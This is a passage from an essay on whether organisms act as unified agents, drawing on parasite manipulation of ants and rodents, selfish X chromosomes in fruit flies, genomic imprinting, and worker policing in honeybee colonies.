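*The First of Us*, a preprint by Beckerson, Werner and colleagues (2025), provides more direct evidence. They identified a small protein that a related fungus makes in much larger amounts while its ant is climbing than when the fungus grows in a laboratory medium. They produced the protein in bacteria and injected it into healthy carpenter ants. The injected ants spent more time near citronella, which normally repels insects, touched other ants less often with their antennae, and clustered less with their nestmates.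 The protein seems to dull their sense of smell. This ties a fungal gene to the social withdrawal that comes before an infected ant leaves the nest, but the injected ants didn't climb and bite, so the genes behind the bite remain unknown.

### An ant that works for the fungus

On its last morning, an ant infected with the fungus may be more coherent than an ant infected with a fluke ever is. The ant with the fluke alternates between its own work and a behaviour that serves the fluke, whereas the ant with the fungus never goes back to work. Its legs keep it among the low plants, its jaws fasten it to a leaf vein, and its wasted muscles prevent it from letting go. The convulsions may also contribute. They undo the ant's climbing, but Hughes and colleagues suggest that they keep it from getting back to the canopy, so the climbing and the falling could serve the same endpoint. No one has shown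 this, and the convulsions might just be a symptom.

Hughes and colleagues write that such an ant represents "a fungal genome expressing fungal behavior through the body of an ant." If so, we can describe the ant and the fungus as one system with one goal, which is to put the fungus where it can grow and spread. For the last few hours of the ant's life, this description does better than one that gives the ant a goal of its own, because little of what the ant does seems to serve its colony. After the bite, for example, it ignored an approaching ant of another species, although healthy workers attack such ants at food sources. The description does not do better over the ant's whole life, because its legs and jaws served the colony before the infection took hold.

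The two readings of coherence also give different answers here. On the proximate reading, the ant's jaws contribute to the fungus's endpoint because that is what they now do. On the evolutionary reading, the jaws don't belong to the fungus, because they evolved by helping ants to carry, dig and fight. Only the fungus's way of taking them over evolved for its benefit. Okasha grounds unity of purpose in genes with shared interests, so the ant and fungus together lack it, even when every part seems to push in the same direction.

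A description without goals is still a serious alternative. "Wander, climb whatever is near, and bite a vein around noon" predicts much of the ants' behavior, including the hour of the bite, which the goal alone would not predict. As with the fluke, the goal is most useful for comparing populations. *Evaluating the tradeoffs of a generalist parasitoid fungus, Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* reports that infected ants bite twigs in temperate forests, where the fungus takes longer to develop than the leaves stay on the trees. The rule about veins fails there, but someone who knew that the fungus needed a lasting perch could have predicted that the ants would bite twigs.

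### Does the fungus see through the ant's eyes?

Parise, Tibbett and Pickles go further and suggest that the fungus may perceive its surroundings through the ant. They define cognition very broadly, so that any organism that senses its environment, processes what it senses and acts on it is cognitive, even without a brain. They also draw on the philosophical idea of extended cognition, that things outside an organism can be part of its thinking, as a phone might be for someone who uses it to find the way.

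Parise and colleagues' main evidence is about light. In Taiwan, Chung and colleagues found that the heads of dead infected ants tended to point toward gaps in the canopy. In the Amazon, Andriolli and colleagues hung shading screens over some plots of forest, and infected ants died more often in the unshaded plots. Those that died in the shaded plots were mostly at the edges, where light came in from the side, and the few in the middle had climbed higher. Temperature and humidity hardly differed between the plots, so the ants were probably responding to the light itself. A fungus outside an ant can't walk toward a bright spot, and many fungi avoid light. Parise and colleagues argue that only the fungus and the ant together can find such a spot, so the ant's eyes may be part of the fungus's own cognitive system.

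They raise the best objection themselves, which is that the fungus could release chemicals that make the ant seek light, and the ant's brain could do the rest. Similarly, if you give someone very salty food, they will go and look for water, but you aren't looking through their eyes while they do it. To decide between the two accounts, they propose a test from the philosophy of neuroscience called mutual manipulability. If a thing is part of an organism's cognition, changing it should change the organism's cognitive state, and vice versa. Spiders and their webs seem to meet this standard. Hungry spiders tighten their threads, which helps them detect prey, and when an experimenter pulls on some threads, the spider attends to that part of the web.

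Parise and colleagues propose covering the ants' eyes to see whether the ants still find a suitable place to die. This alone wouldn't settle much, since an ant that the fungus had merely made to seek light would also get lost. They also propose a more informative test of whether what the ant sees affects the fungus, for instance by changing which chemicals it releases, and whether blocking those chemicals changes the ant's course. If the fungus releases the same chemicals in the dark as in the light, the comparison with salty food is the better one.

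Nobody has run these experiments, and Parise and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence yet of extended cognition in any fungus. The protein that dulls the ant's sense of smell fits the simpler account slightly better. Beckerson and colleagues suggest that an ant that can't smell well may rely more on its eyes, which could help explain why it heads for the light. The fungus would then steer the ant by removing information, without perceiving anything. But the fungus presumably makes many other substances, so this is only a hint.

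The dispute matters more for where to draw the boundary of the system than for whose goal the climb serves. Dawkins's account requires only that fungal genes cause the climb and benefit from it, so the climb can be for the fungus, in the evolutionary sense, even if the fungus detects nothing the ant sees.

### Rats and the smell of cats

*Toxoplasma* can live in any warm-blooded animal, but it reproduces sexually only in the gut of cats. Infected cats shed it in their faeces, and a rat that swallows it may carry cysts in its brain for the rest of its life. According to *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association* (Vyas, 2015), reaching a cat allows the parasite to recombine its genes and to infect grazing animals, which don't eat infected animals. A parasite that made rats easier for cats to catch would seem to have an advantage.

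In *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (2000), Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald tested this idea with smells, because letting cats hunt the rats would have been unethical. Joanne Webster describes the set-up in a memoir, *Who makes the decisions?* (2025). Each rat spent a night in an outdoor pen two metres square. Each corner had nest boxes with a different smell: the rat's own bedding, fresh woodchips with water, woodchips with cat urine, or woodchips with rabbit urine. The researchers included rabbit urine because rabbits are mammals that don't eat rats. They moved the smells between tests and scored 670 hours of video without knowing which rats were infected. Uninfected rats strongly avoided the areas that smelled of cat, and infected rats did not. Webster recalls that infected rats were significantly attracted to those areas, but the original abstract reports only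 that aversion turned into attraction "in some cases".

Berdoy and colleagues thought the effect was selective, and other work on rats supports them. In *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways*, House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011) report that the infection doesn't change rats' response to the smell of other predators or their performance on anxiety tests. In *Parasite-altered behaviour*, Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald describe a colony of 36 rats in which infected animals ranked as high and mated as often as the others, which one wouldn't expect of sick rats. Webster also found that infected rats were more active at night, whereas illness tends to keep an animal in its burrow. She found no such changes with the many other parasites her wild rats carried. Those parasites spread directly between rats and would die if a cat ate their host.

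But some of these changes aren't specific to cats, although they leave the rats' social behavior intact. The infected rats in the colony explored new things more readily, and infected wild rats were less wary of unfamiliar food and containers. A bold, restless rat is easier for a cat to catch, but also for a fox or a stoat, and it is more likely to eat poison.

A later rat experiment is also ambiguous. *Toxoplasma gondii induced cognitive impairment in rats via dysregulation of dopamine receptors* reports that infected rats spent more time near cat urine than near dog urine or water. The averages were about 37 for cat and 26 for dog, but each varied by about 17 either way, in groups of only six rats. Berdoy and colleagues would expect a difference in this direction, but it is small compared with the variation among rats.

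### Mice that feared less of everything

The strongest challenge to the story about cats comes from Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*. They gave infected and uninfected mice a long series of tests. In a raised maze with two walled arms and two open ones, the infected mice spent more time in the open arms, which mice usually avoid. They also poked their heads into more holes in a board. When an experimenter put a gloved hand into the cage, the infected mice approached and explored it, while uninfected mice kept away or tried to bury it.

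The researchers then tested the response to cats in two ways. When bobcat urine was the only smell available, infected mice were clearly attracted to it. When the mice could choose among bobcat urine, fox urine, guinea pig urine and their own bedding, the infected ones left their bedding more readily but spent the extra time near the fox and guinea pig urine, not the bobcat urine. Infected mice were also more willing to come out of hiding when an anaesthetised rat, a predator of mice, lay in the open. The hypothesis that infected mice are less afraid predicts the results with several smells better than the hypothesis that they seek cats. A researcher who had offered only bobcat urine would have concluded that infected mice like cats.

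Boillat and colleagues think brain inflammation causes the unusual behavior. Mice with more cysts had higher levels of immune signals and behaved more unusually, and strains that left few cysts had little effect. They also mention that *Eimeria vermiformis*, a gut parasite, makes mice less afraid of predators. *Eimeria* never enters the brain, and because it has only one host, it does not obviously benefit when the mouse is eaten. If it can lower a mouse's fear as a side effect, *Toxoplasma* may do the same.

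However, the evidence about inflammation is mixed. *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, a review, points out that some strains that leave no lasting cysts in the mouse brain still change behaviour. Researchers have also reversed the change by blocking molecular events in small regions of the brain, which is unlikely to have affected the number of cysts. The review suggests that the effect may be specific in some hosts and general in others, which would explain much of the disagreement. Webster notes that infected mice become ill in a way that infected rats do not, so results from mice may not apply to rats. Likewise, her finding that other parasites didn't change rats' behaviour may not apply to mice.

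Boillat and colleagues reject cat-specific attraction in mice but accept that the change may be adaptive. A bold mouse is easier for a cat to catch, and if some other predator eats it, the parasite can infect that animal and may spread further without sexual reproduction. But this explanation widens the parasite's proposed endpoint from "a cat" to "a cat or some other warm-blooded meat-eater" after the results are known, so it needs new evidence. It also doesn't explain why infected mice would be more interested in guinea pigs.

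Worth, Lymbery and Thompson had already questioned the adaptive explanation in a 2013 review, *Adaptive host manipulation by Toxoplasma gondii: fact or fiction?* One reason is that the parasite can persist without cats. Webster studied a colony of rats kept in an enclosure for about three years without direct exposure to cats. About 35 percent were infected, the same share as among wild rats, and she thinks the parasite had spread mostly from mothers to their pups. A parasite that spreads this way loses the chance to infect a mother's later pups if a cat eats her early.

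### Poulin's criteria

In 1995 the parasitologist Robert Poulin complained that biologists were too quick to call any change in an infected animal adaptive. He proposed four marks of a real adaptation:

1. The change is complex.
2. It looks designed for its supposed purpose.
3. Similar changes have evolved independently in other lineages.
4. It increases the fitness of the parasite, or of the host if the adaptation is the host's.

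Complexity matters because damage is unlikely to produce a long series of useful steps by accident. The ant comes down from the canopy, stays down, climbs a little way, finds a vein, bites at noon and can't let go. Sickness alone is unlikely to cause all of this. The change in rodents is simple by comparison, since a single reduction in fear could produce most of what Boillat and colleagues saw. The change could still be adaptive, because natural selection can favour simple changes too, but complexity gives no reason to think it is.

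The place where the ants die also suits the fungus well. For rodents, the fit depends on which experiments one believes. Some rat studies report that infected rats lose only their fear of cats, which would fit the parasite's life cycle very closely. A general loss of fear would fit it only loosely, and would suit any parasite that benefits when something eats its host.

Independent evolution also supports the case for the fungus. Another fungus makes dung flies settle in a consistent position before they die, and the liver fluke, an animal only very distantly related to these fungi, makes ants bite plants. There is a similar case for *Toxoplasma*. Andersen and colleagues mention small crustaceans that normally stay at the bottom of a lake but swim toward the light when they carry a parasitic worm, which brings them near the ducks that the worm needs to infect. But *Eimeria* infection can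 produce a similar change even though the parasite gains nothing from it. A tester therefore has to check that the parasites share the same problem, rather than just count similar cases.

The two cases differ most in the evidence that the changed behavior benefits the parasite. Andersen's team showed that the fungus in their sample failed almost completely in the two other places they tried. They measured its growth, not how many new ants it infected, but a fungus with no stalk can't spread its sexual spores. I know of no comparable result in the *Toxoplasma* experiments above. They measured rodents' responses to smells, objects and an unconscious rat, but not whether cats catch infected rodents more often.

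Benefit to the parasite wouldn't be enough on its own either, since an illness might help it by chance. Webster cites a study of sea otters off California that found those with moderate to severe brain inflammation from *Toxoplasma* were 3.7 times as likely to be attacked by sharks. The parasite can't reproduce sexually in a shark, so she treats such effects as by-products. Infection can therefore greatly raise the risk from predators without helping the parasite.

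### Boundary, beneficiary and illness

Before testing an infected animal for coherence, a tester has to decide whether the parasite is part of the system. The ant and fungus together are coherent for a morning. The rat and its parasite together are mostly coherent, since infected rats still compete for food, rank and mates, but they are careless around predators. Without the parasite, the system is a rat with less fear than it ought to have. Either boundary can be reasonable, but a tester who switches partway through could find unity or conflict at will.

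The tester also has to name a candidate beneficiary and say what would count as a benefit to it. For *Toxoplasma*, "getting into a cat" is too narrow, because the parasite also passes from mother to pup. The number of copies of its genes that reach new hosts by any route is better, though much harder to measure. Some changes may also benefit both parasite and host. *Toxoplasma gondii infection enhances the kairomonal valence of rat urine* reports that infection makes male rats more attractive to females, which could give the rat more offspring while helping the parasite to spread through mating and from mother to young. A behaviour that benefits both can't show whose goal it serves. Only cases where their interests diverge can do that, so the test relies heavily on predation by cats, which helps the parasite and kills the rat.

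Finally, the tester needs evidence that the change is more than a side effect of illness. The tester could compare *Toxoplasma* with an infection that causes about as much inflammation but gains nothing when a predator eats the host. If both make rats equally bold toward cats, foxes and strange objects, illness is the simpler explanation. If only *Toxoplasma* reduces rats' fear of cats, and it does not reduce their fear of foxes, illness is a poor explanation even if inflammation is part of the mechanism.

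A researcher might be able to get the missing evidence about predation without feeding rats to cats, by testing the rats that farm cats already catch and comparing them with rats from live traps on the same farms. Suppose that 35 percent of the trapped rats are infected, as in Webster's surveys, and that 50 percent of the rats caught by cats are (an invented figure). If the trapped rats are representative of the farm's rats, cats take infected rats about 1.9 times as often as uninfected ones. But infected rats are less wary of new objects, so they probably enter traps more readily. If only 25 percent of the rats on the farm were infected, the true ratio would be 3. The researcher would have to correct for this bias, and would also want to know whether owls and foxes take infected rats just as often.

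## Genes that act against the fly that carries them

A tester can treat a fluke or a fungus as separate from the ant it infects, because ants live well without one. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, the conflict comes from the X chromosome, which the fly can't do without. Some males carry a version called SR, for "sex ratio", and have almost no sons. This is intragenomic conflict, in which selection favours incompatible effects from different genes in one body.

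### How the Y-bearing sperm die

A male fly has one X and one Y chromosome. To make sperm, a cell copies its chromosomes and then divides twice. The first division separates the X from the Y, and the second separates the two copies of each. Normally, two of the four resulting sperm carry an X and produce daughters, and the other two carry a Y and produce sons.

In a male with SR, the two copies of the Y fail to separate at the second division. The cells that would have become Y-bearing sperm develop abnormally as they lengthen and split off from one another, and die. Nobody yet knows how SR targets the Y, according to *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019).

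*Winter is coming*, a study of sperm competition in this species, reports that more than 95 percent of an SR male's sperm carry SR. The rest have neither an X nor a Y. *Male sex-ratio trait in Drosophila pseudoobscura* (Cobbs and Gordon, 1991) reports that about 1 percent of an SR male's offspring are sons, all sterile because they come from the sperm without a sex chromosome.

This reduces the male's fertility. Policansky (1974) reported in *Sex-ratio, meiotic drive, and group selection in Drosophila pseudoobscura* that SR males make only about half as many sperm as ordinary males and can fertilize about half as many eggs.

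### One generation of transmission

Suppose an ordinary male fathers 50 daughters, who inherit his X, and 50 sons, who inherit his Y. About 50 of the 100 offspring inherit any given copy of a gene on his other chromosomes. The table compares him with three SR males whose fertility differs. It leaves out the few sterile sons.

| Father (invented figures) | Daughters (copies of his X) | Sons (copies of his Y) | Copies of one of his other genes |
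|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SR, full fertility | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| SR, 80 percent fertility | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| SR, half fertility | 50 | 0 | 25 |

SR leaves more copies than an ordinary X whenever the male carrying it has more than half as many offspring as an ordinary male. At 80 percent fertility, the male has a fifth fewer offspring and his other genes leave a fifth fewer copies, but SR can still spread because it leaves 60 percent more copies than an ordinary X would.

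SR's gain across a whole population is smaller, because SR has this advantage only in males. Suppose that 10 percent of the X chromosomes in each sex are SR and there are 100 males. If ordinary males have 10 offspring each and SR males have 8, SR rises to about 11.8 percent of the X chromosomes in the next generation, and the males have 530 daughters and 450 sons in total. If SR males have only 5 offspring each, SR stays at 10 percent.

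The shortage of sons further disadvantages an SR male's other genes. Every fly has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, the average son leaves more offspring than the average daughter, about 18 percent more with 530 daughters and 450 sons. An SR male produces only daughters, the sex that leaves fewer offspring on average.

### What holds SR back

If every male carried SR, no fertile sons would be born and the population would die out, as some laboratory populations have. In the wild, SR reaches a frequency of about 30 percent near the US-Mexico border, becomes rarer further north, and is absent in Canada. Price and colleagues report that this pattern has hardly changed in at least 80 years.

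Policansky thought that the loss of fertility explained the balance. With exactly half the usual fertility, SR would gain nothing, as the last row of the table shows. But Price and colleagues point out that SR males still supply enough sperm to keep a female highly fertile. SR males do much worse when a female mates with several males and the sperm compete. Price, Bretman and colleagues (2008), in *Sex Ratio Distorter Reduces Sperm Competitive Ability in an Insect*, found that SR males were very poor competitors, partly because they transferred fewer sperm. So how much SR harms a male's reproduction probably depends on how often females mate again.

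Females mate with more males in the north, where SR is rare. But a model based on the SR system suggests that this difference isn't enough to keep SR at stable levels, and that SR must also harm females. In experiments by Price and colleagues, females with two copies of SR produced fewer than half as many offspring as other females. This harm affects more females as SR spreads. About 1 percent of females have two copies if a tenth of X chromosomes are SR, compared with 9 percent if three tenths are.

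Earlier studies disagreed about this disadvantage, which may vary from place to place. *Sex ratio polymorphism in Drosophila pseudoobscura* (Beckenbach, 1991) found that females with two copies of SR laid fewer eggs at one site in southeastern Arizona. In Tucson, however, SR increased about as fast as expected if nothing opposed it.

### Could the male simply want daughters?

Okasha uses the SR male as an example of partial disunity. Most of the fly's traits, such as its mating behaviour, tend to increase its reproductive success, but the loss of Y-bearing sperm does not. That loss evolved because it benefits the X chromosome.

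SR males have only daughters even when females are common, although a male whose sex ratio served his own reproduction should then have more sons. This counts against a single-agent model that gives the male the goal of having daughters, even though biologists have successfully explained many sex ratios as the best choice for the parent. A divided model, which gives the fly and its X chromosome different goals, also predicts which males will have no sons. A female with one SR chromosome passes it to half of her sons, and those sons will have only daughters.

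The rule "Males with SR have no fertile sons" predicts this just as well without mentioning goals. As with the fluke, the second goal becomes useful when we consider a wider range of cases. If killing sperm benefits the X at the expense of other chromosomes, genes that stop it should evolve on those chromosomes. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, report that in most species with this kind of X chromosome, researchers have found such genes on both the Y and the non-sex chromosomes. The rule about SR males doesn't predict these genes.

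The result also depends on which fly we test. SR does not kill sperm in females, and Price and colleagues found that females with one copy did not have significantly fewer offspring. A female with one copy could therefore pass the test even though a son who inherits that chromosome from her would fail it.

According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Paradox of the Organism* (2025), an essay collection edited by J. Arvid Ågren and Manus Patten, one contributor treats "conflict" within an organism as a metaphor and thinks we should view selfish parts, such as cancers, as separate from the organism. This is harder to do for SR than for a tumour, because the inversions that distinguish SR (stretches of chromosome in reversed order) contain more than 2,100 genes, and the fly relies on its X for ordinary life. A tester could treat just the genes that kill sperm as separate, but nobody has identified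 them yet.

### A mouse that kills her own pups

Okasha's imagined mouse gene causes a different kind of failure by making a mother kill any pup that lacks a copy. Suppose a mother with one copy has eight pups by a male with none, and four of the pups inherit the gene. If she tries to rear all eight, she has too little milk and only four survive, two of them carriers. If she kills the four that lack the gene, three of the others survive. The killing raises the number of surviving carriers from two to three but reduces the mother's surviving offspring from four to three.

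Okasha thinks a person has unity of purpose only if their goals fit together and their actions tend to further those goals. He compares the fly to a person whose goals conflict, since one of its traits serves a different goal from the rest. He compares the mouse to a person who acts against one of her own goals, since the mouse's goal is to leave surviving offspring and she kills them.

This distinction is less clear for genes than for people. Killing the pups benefits the mouse's gene, just as killing sperm benefits SR, so we could also describe the mouse as having a part with a different goal. Both animals fail the criterion's second condition because a part of each regularly works against the animal's reproduction. The clearest difference is that the mouse has to find, recognise and kill a pup, whereas SR acts on cells in the testis. People are more likely to say that an animal wants something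 when its whole body is involved, so the mouse is easier to misdescribe.

Okasha says the mouse is less far-fetched than it sounds, and there are similar cases in flies. A father passes his X to his daughters but not his sons, so it can gain if the sons do badly and the daughters face less competition. Friberg, Stewart and Rice (2011) develop this idea and present evidence for it in *Empirical Evidence for Son-Killing X Chromosomes and the Operation of SA-Zygotic Drive*. *An X-Linked Sex Ratio Distorter in Drosophila simulans* describes an X chromosome that kills or disables both sperm and sons that don't carry it. Unlike the imagined mouse gene, it doesn't need a parent to do the killing.

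### The parliament of genes

If genes can do this, it is surprising that animals function as coherent wholes as well as they do. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, call this the paradox of the organism. The biologist Egbert Leigh had suggested an answer, the parliament of genes. When a selfish gene spreads, far more genes lose than gain, so a mutation that silences it is likely to arise in one of the losers. Leigh called the few genes that gain the cabal and the rest the commonwealth.

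Scott and West turned this argument into a mathematical model. A distorter is a gene that changes some trait by an amount *k*, away from the value that is best for the organism. This gets the distorter into more than half of the offspring of a parent with one copy, a share of (1 + *t*)/2, but it reduces the parent's number of offspring by a fraction *c*. Both *t* and *c* increase with *k*. The distorter spreads from rarity if

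*c* < *t*(1 − *c*)

If every offspring inherits the distorter, *t* is 1 and the condition becomes *c* < ½, the same threshold as for the SR male in the table.

A suppressor is a gene elsewhere in the genome that switches the distorter off but lowers the organism's fitness by *s*. When the distorter is common, the suppressor spreads if *s* < *c*, that is, if it lowers fitness less than the distorter does.

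Scott and West assume in some of their calculations that a distorter of strength *k* gets into (1 + *k*)/2 of offspring and reduces the organism's reproduction by *k*/2, while suppressing it reduces reproduction by 10 percent. A weak distorter with *k* = 0.1 gets into 55 percent of offspring and reduces reproduction by only 5 percent, so it persists. A strong distorter with *k* = 0.6 gets into 80 percent of offspring and reduces reproduction by 30 percent, so a suppressor spreads and the distorter disappears.

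Selection can strengthen a weak distorter until it brings about its own suppression. A mutant that distorts the trait a little more will replace the original as long as its extra transmission outweighs the extra harm. Under the same assumptions, these replacements continue past *k* = 0.2, where selection starts to favor suppression.

All this assumes that a suppressor is available when the organism needs one. Scott and West also considered what happens if distorters and suppressors keep arising by mutation. If both arise equally often per gene, and the cabal makes up a fraction θ of the genome, the average distortion over evolutionary time is roughly

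*k* × θ/(1 − θ)

In women, the genes that would benefit from a bias toward daughters are those on the X chromosomes and outside the nucleus, about 4 percent of all genes. A distorter strong enough to trigger suppression would therefore have only about 4 percent of its full effect on average. If these genes made up half the genome, the distorter would have its full effect.

Another fruit fly, *Drosophila simulans*, fits the model well. Over about two decades, a selfish X chromosome called *Paris* spread from southeast Africa into other parts of Africa and the islands of the Indian Ocean, and many populations became mostly female. Suppressors followed within years and restored the usual sex ratio. The same species has another selfish gene on the X, *Dox*. Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007) showed in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II* that the gene that suppresses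 *Dox* originated as a copy of it. The suppressor seems to work by RNA interference, in which a cell destroys a gene's RNA messages before it can make proteins from them. Scott and West think this harms the fly very little.

### Eighty years without a suppressor

SR itself fits the model badly. It does a lot of harm, and its inversions are more than a million years old, yet nobody has found a gene that suppresses it. Price and colleagues doubt that researchers have missed one, because large studies in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s looked in the populations where it should have been. The species can evolve suppressors, since a subspecies in Colombia completely suppresses a younger selfish X of its own.

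They suggest that SR may have become too complicated to suppress. Each time a suppressor evolved, selection would have favoured a change in SR that evaded it, and the inversions would have kept these changes together. A new suppressor might now have to overcome all of them at once. But Price and colleagues note that if the old suppressors are gone, the defences against them no longer do anything and should have decayed.

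Females may partly substitute for a suppressor by mating with more males. In laboratory populations with SR, they rapidly evolved to do this, which puts SR males at a disadvantage. This protects the rest of the genome to some extent through competition between males, but the SR male still makes no Y-bearing sperm, so he is no more coherent than before.

Scott and West claim only that distortion is usually suppressed or weak, so one unsuppressed chromosome doesn't refute them. But known cases are a poor guide to what is usual. Price and colleagues note that biologists have mostly found strong distorters, which produce conspicuous families of daughters, in well-studied animals such as mice and flies. Many weak ones may have gone unnoticed.

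### How much conflict can unity bear?

Wilson objected that it is hard to say how much disunity an agent can have. Scott and West's model suggests a limit for each distorter. If a suppressor is available, the distorter can't keep reducing the organism's number of offspring by much more than suppression would. If suppression reduces that number by 1 percent, any distorter that lasts should reduce it by about 1 percent or less, and the single-agent model will be only slightly wrong about the trait the distorter affects.

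However, the limit applies to each distorter separately. Twenty distorters that affect different traits and each reduce reproduction by 1 percent could together reduce it by about 18 percent, and none of them would be harmful enough to provoke suppression. The animal would then look unified whichever trait we examined, but it would reproduce much less than it could have. Scott and West's results make this less likely for distorters that can grow stronger, but they don't rule it out.

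A fly with a silenced distorter has a normal sex ratio and may pass the test, although two of its genes still have opposed evolutionary interests. Crosses between *Drosophila* species have revealed such conflicts, because some hybrids inherit a distorter without its suppressor and have mostly offspring of one sex. A tester who includes hybrids in the range may therefore find conflict that doesn't show in ordinary flies. For ordinary flies, the pass is still correct on the proximate reading, since a silenced gene isn't working against anything.

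The SR male is too internally divided to be treated as a single agent when it comes to his sperm. The single-agent model predicts that he will have sons, which he never does, but it still works for how he feeds, flies and courts.

### Genes from the mother and genes from the father

Selfish chromosomes gain by getting into more sperm or eggs. Genes can also conflict after fertilization because they came from different parents. In genomic imprinting, a gene's effects depend on whether the animal inherited it from its mother or its father.

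Suppose a young animal's mother will have her next offspring by a different male. Taking more milk now would raise the young animal's chance of survival by 10 percentage points but lower the next offspring's by 30. A gene the animal inherited from its mother has an even chance of also being in the next offspring, so the expected loss is 15 points, which is more than the gain. For a gene from its father there is no expected loss, because the next offspring has a different father. Selection therefore favours taking the milk if the gene came from the father, but not if it came from the mother. If both offspring had the same father, the calculation would be the same for both genes and there would be no conflict.

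Gardner points out that this conflict must be between particular pieces of DNA, not versions of a gene. The same version may come from the mother in one animal and from the father in another, so it isn't always on the same side. A divided model therefore has to assign the two goals to the copies of the gene in a particular body.

Scott and West also modelled a helping behaviour that depends on a gene active only when it comes from the mother. As before, the distortion stayed small or a suppressor evolved, unless suppression substantially reduced fitness and selection strongly favoured distortion.

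Robert Trivers and David Haig have suggested that imprinting also causes conflict in the human mind. Trivers wrote in 2009 that "we literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". On this view, someone deciding whether to help a half-brother on their mother's side might feel torn because genes from their two parents have opposite effects on the decision.

Okasha calls the hypothesis interesting but speculative and takes no position on it. His argument doesn't need the hypothesis, because it depends on how unified an organism or a person is, not on what causes any disunity. Genes conflict in the SR male without any mental struggle, and a person can be torn between two jobs without any conflict between their genes. To support the hypothesis, researchers would have to show that imprinted genes affect the choices on which maternal and paternal genes have different interests, not just that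 people often feel divided.

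## A honeybee colony and its workers

The opposing genes in a fly have goals only metaphorically. The parts of a honeybee colony are whole animals, each able to find flowers, learn their location and return home. A colony has one queen, tens of thousands of female workers and, for part of the year, a few hundred males (drones). If the criterion can identify a single agent here, it must do so even though the parts are also agents.

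### How a colony adjusts its foraging

Some workers collect nectar, and others wait in the hive to take it from them and process it. *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) draws on work by the biologist Thomas Seeley to describe how these bees jointly decide where and how much to forage. A forager that returns from good flowers performs a waggle dance, which tells other workers where the flowers are. The more profitable her trip, the more waggle runs she makes and the more bees follow her directions. The colony therefore concentrates on the best flowers, although each bee knows about only a few of them.

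Foragers also respond to how much nectar the colony needs. When it needs more, the processing bees crowd toward the entrance, so a returning forager unloads quickly, which makes her dance harder. When nectar comes in faster than the processors can handle it, she has to wait. She then performs the tremble dance instead, which gets other workers to start processing.

If the endpoint is to bring in as much nectar as the colony needs from the best flowers available, and the range is the ordinary weather and flowers of one summer, the colony probably passes, because it can correct a shortage or a glut in several ways, and both dances help. Strassmann and Queller point out that nothing any of these bees does would be very useful by itself. The rules about dancing and unloading predict the colony's adjustments at least as well as the goal does. But someone who knew only the goal could still predict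 that the colony would recover if an experimenter removed half the processing bees, as with the water in the blood.

### Whose sons should a worker raise?

In bees, fertilized eggs develop into females, and unfertilized eggs develop into males, who have no father and only one copy of each gene. Workers can't mate, but they have ovaries, so they can lay eggs that would become males. This creates a conflict over whose sons the colony rears.

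A worker has two copies of each gene, and her relatedness to a male is the chance that he has inherited one picked at random from the two. Her own son inherits one of them, so her relatedness to him is 1/2. Her brother, the queen's son, has the picked copy only if the worker got it from the queen rather than from her father (a chance of 1/2) and the queen also passed it to him (another 1/2), so her relatedness to him is 1/4.

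Another worker's son takes one more step. Let *k* be the queen's effective number of mates, so that two workers have a 1/*k* chance of sharing a father. The other worker has the picked copy through the queen with a chance of 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. She has it through a shared father with a chance of 1/2 × 1/*k*, because a male has only one copy of each gene and passes it to all his daughters. She then passes it to her son half the time, so a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

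½ × (1/4 + 1/(2*k*)) = 1/8 + 1/(4*k*)

| Queen's effective number of mates | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.138 |

A worker's relatedness is 1/4 to a son of the queen and 1/8 + 1/(4*k*) to another worker's son, where *k* is the number of males the queen mated with. When *k* is greater than 2, a worker therefore gains by removing another worker's egg if the colony rears a son of the queen instead. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so a worker gains about 0.1 in relatedness from each exchange. She would gain more by replacing a queen's son with her own. Each worker would therefore do best by laying eggs herself and removing everyone else's.

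This assumes that all else is equal, and in particular that rearing a worker's son takes no more of the colony's resources than rearing a queen's son. If egg-laying workers do less work, a worker can gain by removing their eggs even when the queen has mated only once. She gains if each worker's son she prevents allows the colony to rear more than one and a half extra sons of the queen, since 1.5 × 0.25 equals 0.375.

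### Moving eggs between hives

In *Worker policing in the honeybee*, Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) tested whether workers remove one another's eggs. Ratnieks explains the method in a set of lecture slides, *Male Production*. The researchers used forceps to place male eggs laid by queens and eggs laid by workers in queenless colonies into neighbouring drone cells, where a colony rears males. They then put the comb into another hive, behind a mesh that kept that hive's queen away, and checked it at intervals. After an hour, many of the worker-laid eggs had gone, while queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies discriminated against the worker-laid eggs.

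The workers also make mistakes. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that in earlier experiments of this kind, workers killed about 98 percent of the worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen-laid ones. Much of the queen-laid loss may be due to moving the eggs with forceps into an unfamiliar hive, because workers removed only 9.6 percent of unmoved queen-laid eggs from drone cells over two days.

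Some researchers suspect that workers are just removing eggs that wouldn't hatch. Four studies have compared the hatching rates of worker-laid and queen-laid eggs. Two found that worker-laid eggs hatch less often, one found no difference, and one found that queen-laid eggs hatch slightly less often.

Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, looked for worker-laid eggs in four undisturbed colonies. He chose colonies whose queens had an uncommon form of an enzyme, so that many of the workers' eggs would contain a different form. Of the 413 male eggs he collected at two-hour intervals, 8 could not have been the queen's, compared with only 4 of the 1,549 he left overnight. He also put worker-laid eggs into two of the colonies, and workers removed them fast enough to eliminate half in about 27 minutes. From these results, he estimated that workers lay about 7 percent of male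 eggs, although 4 to 14 percent would fit his data. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

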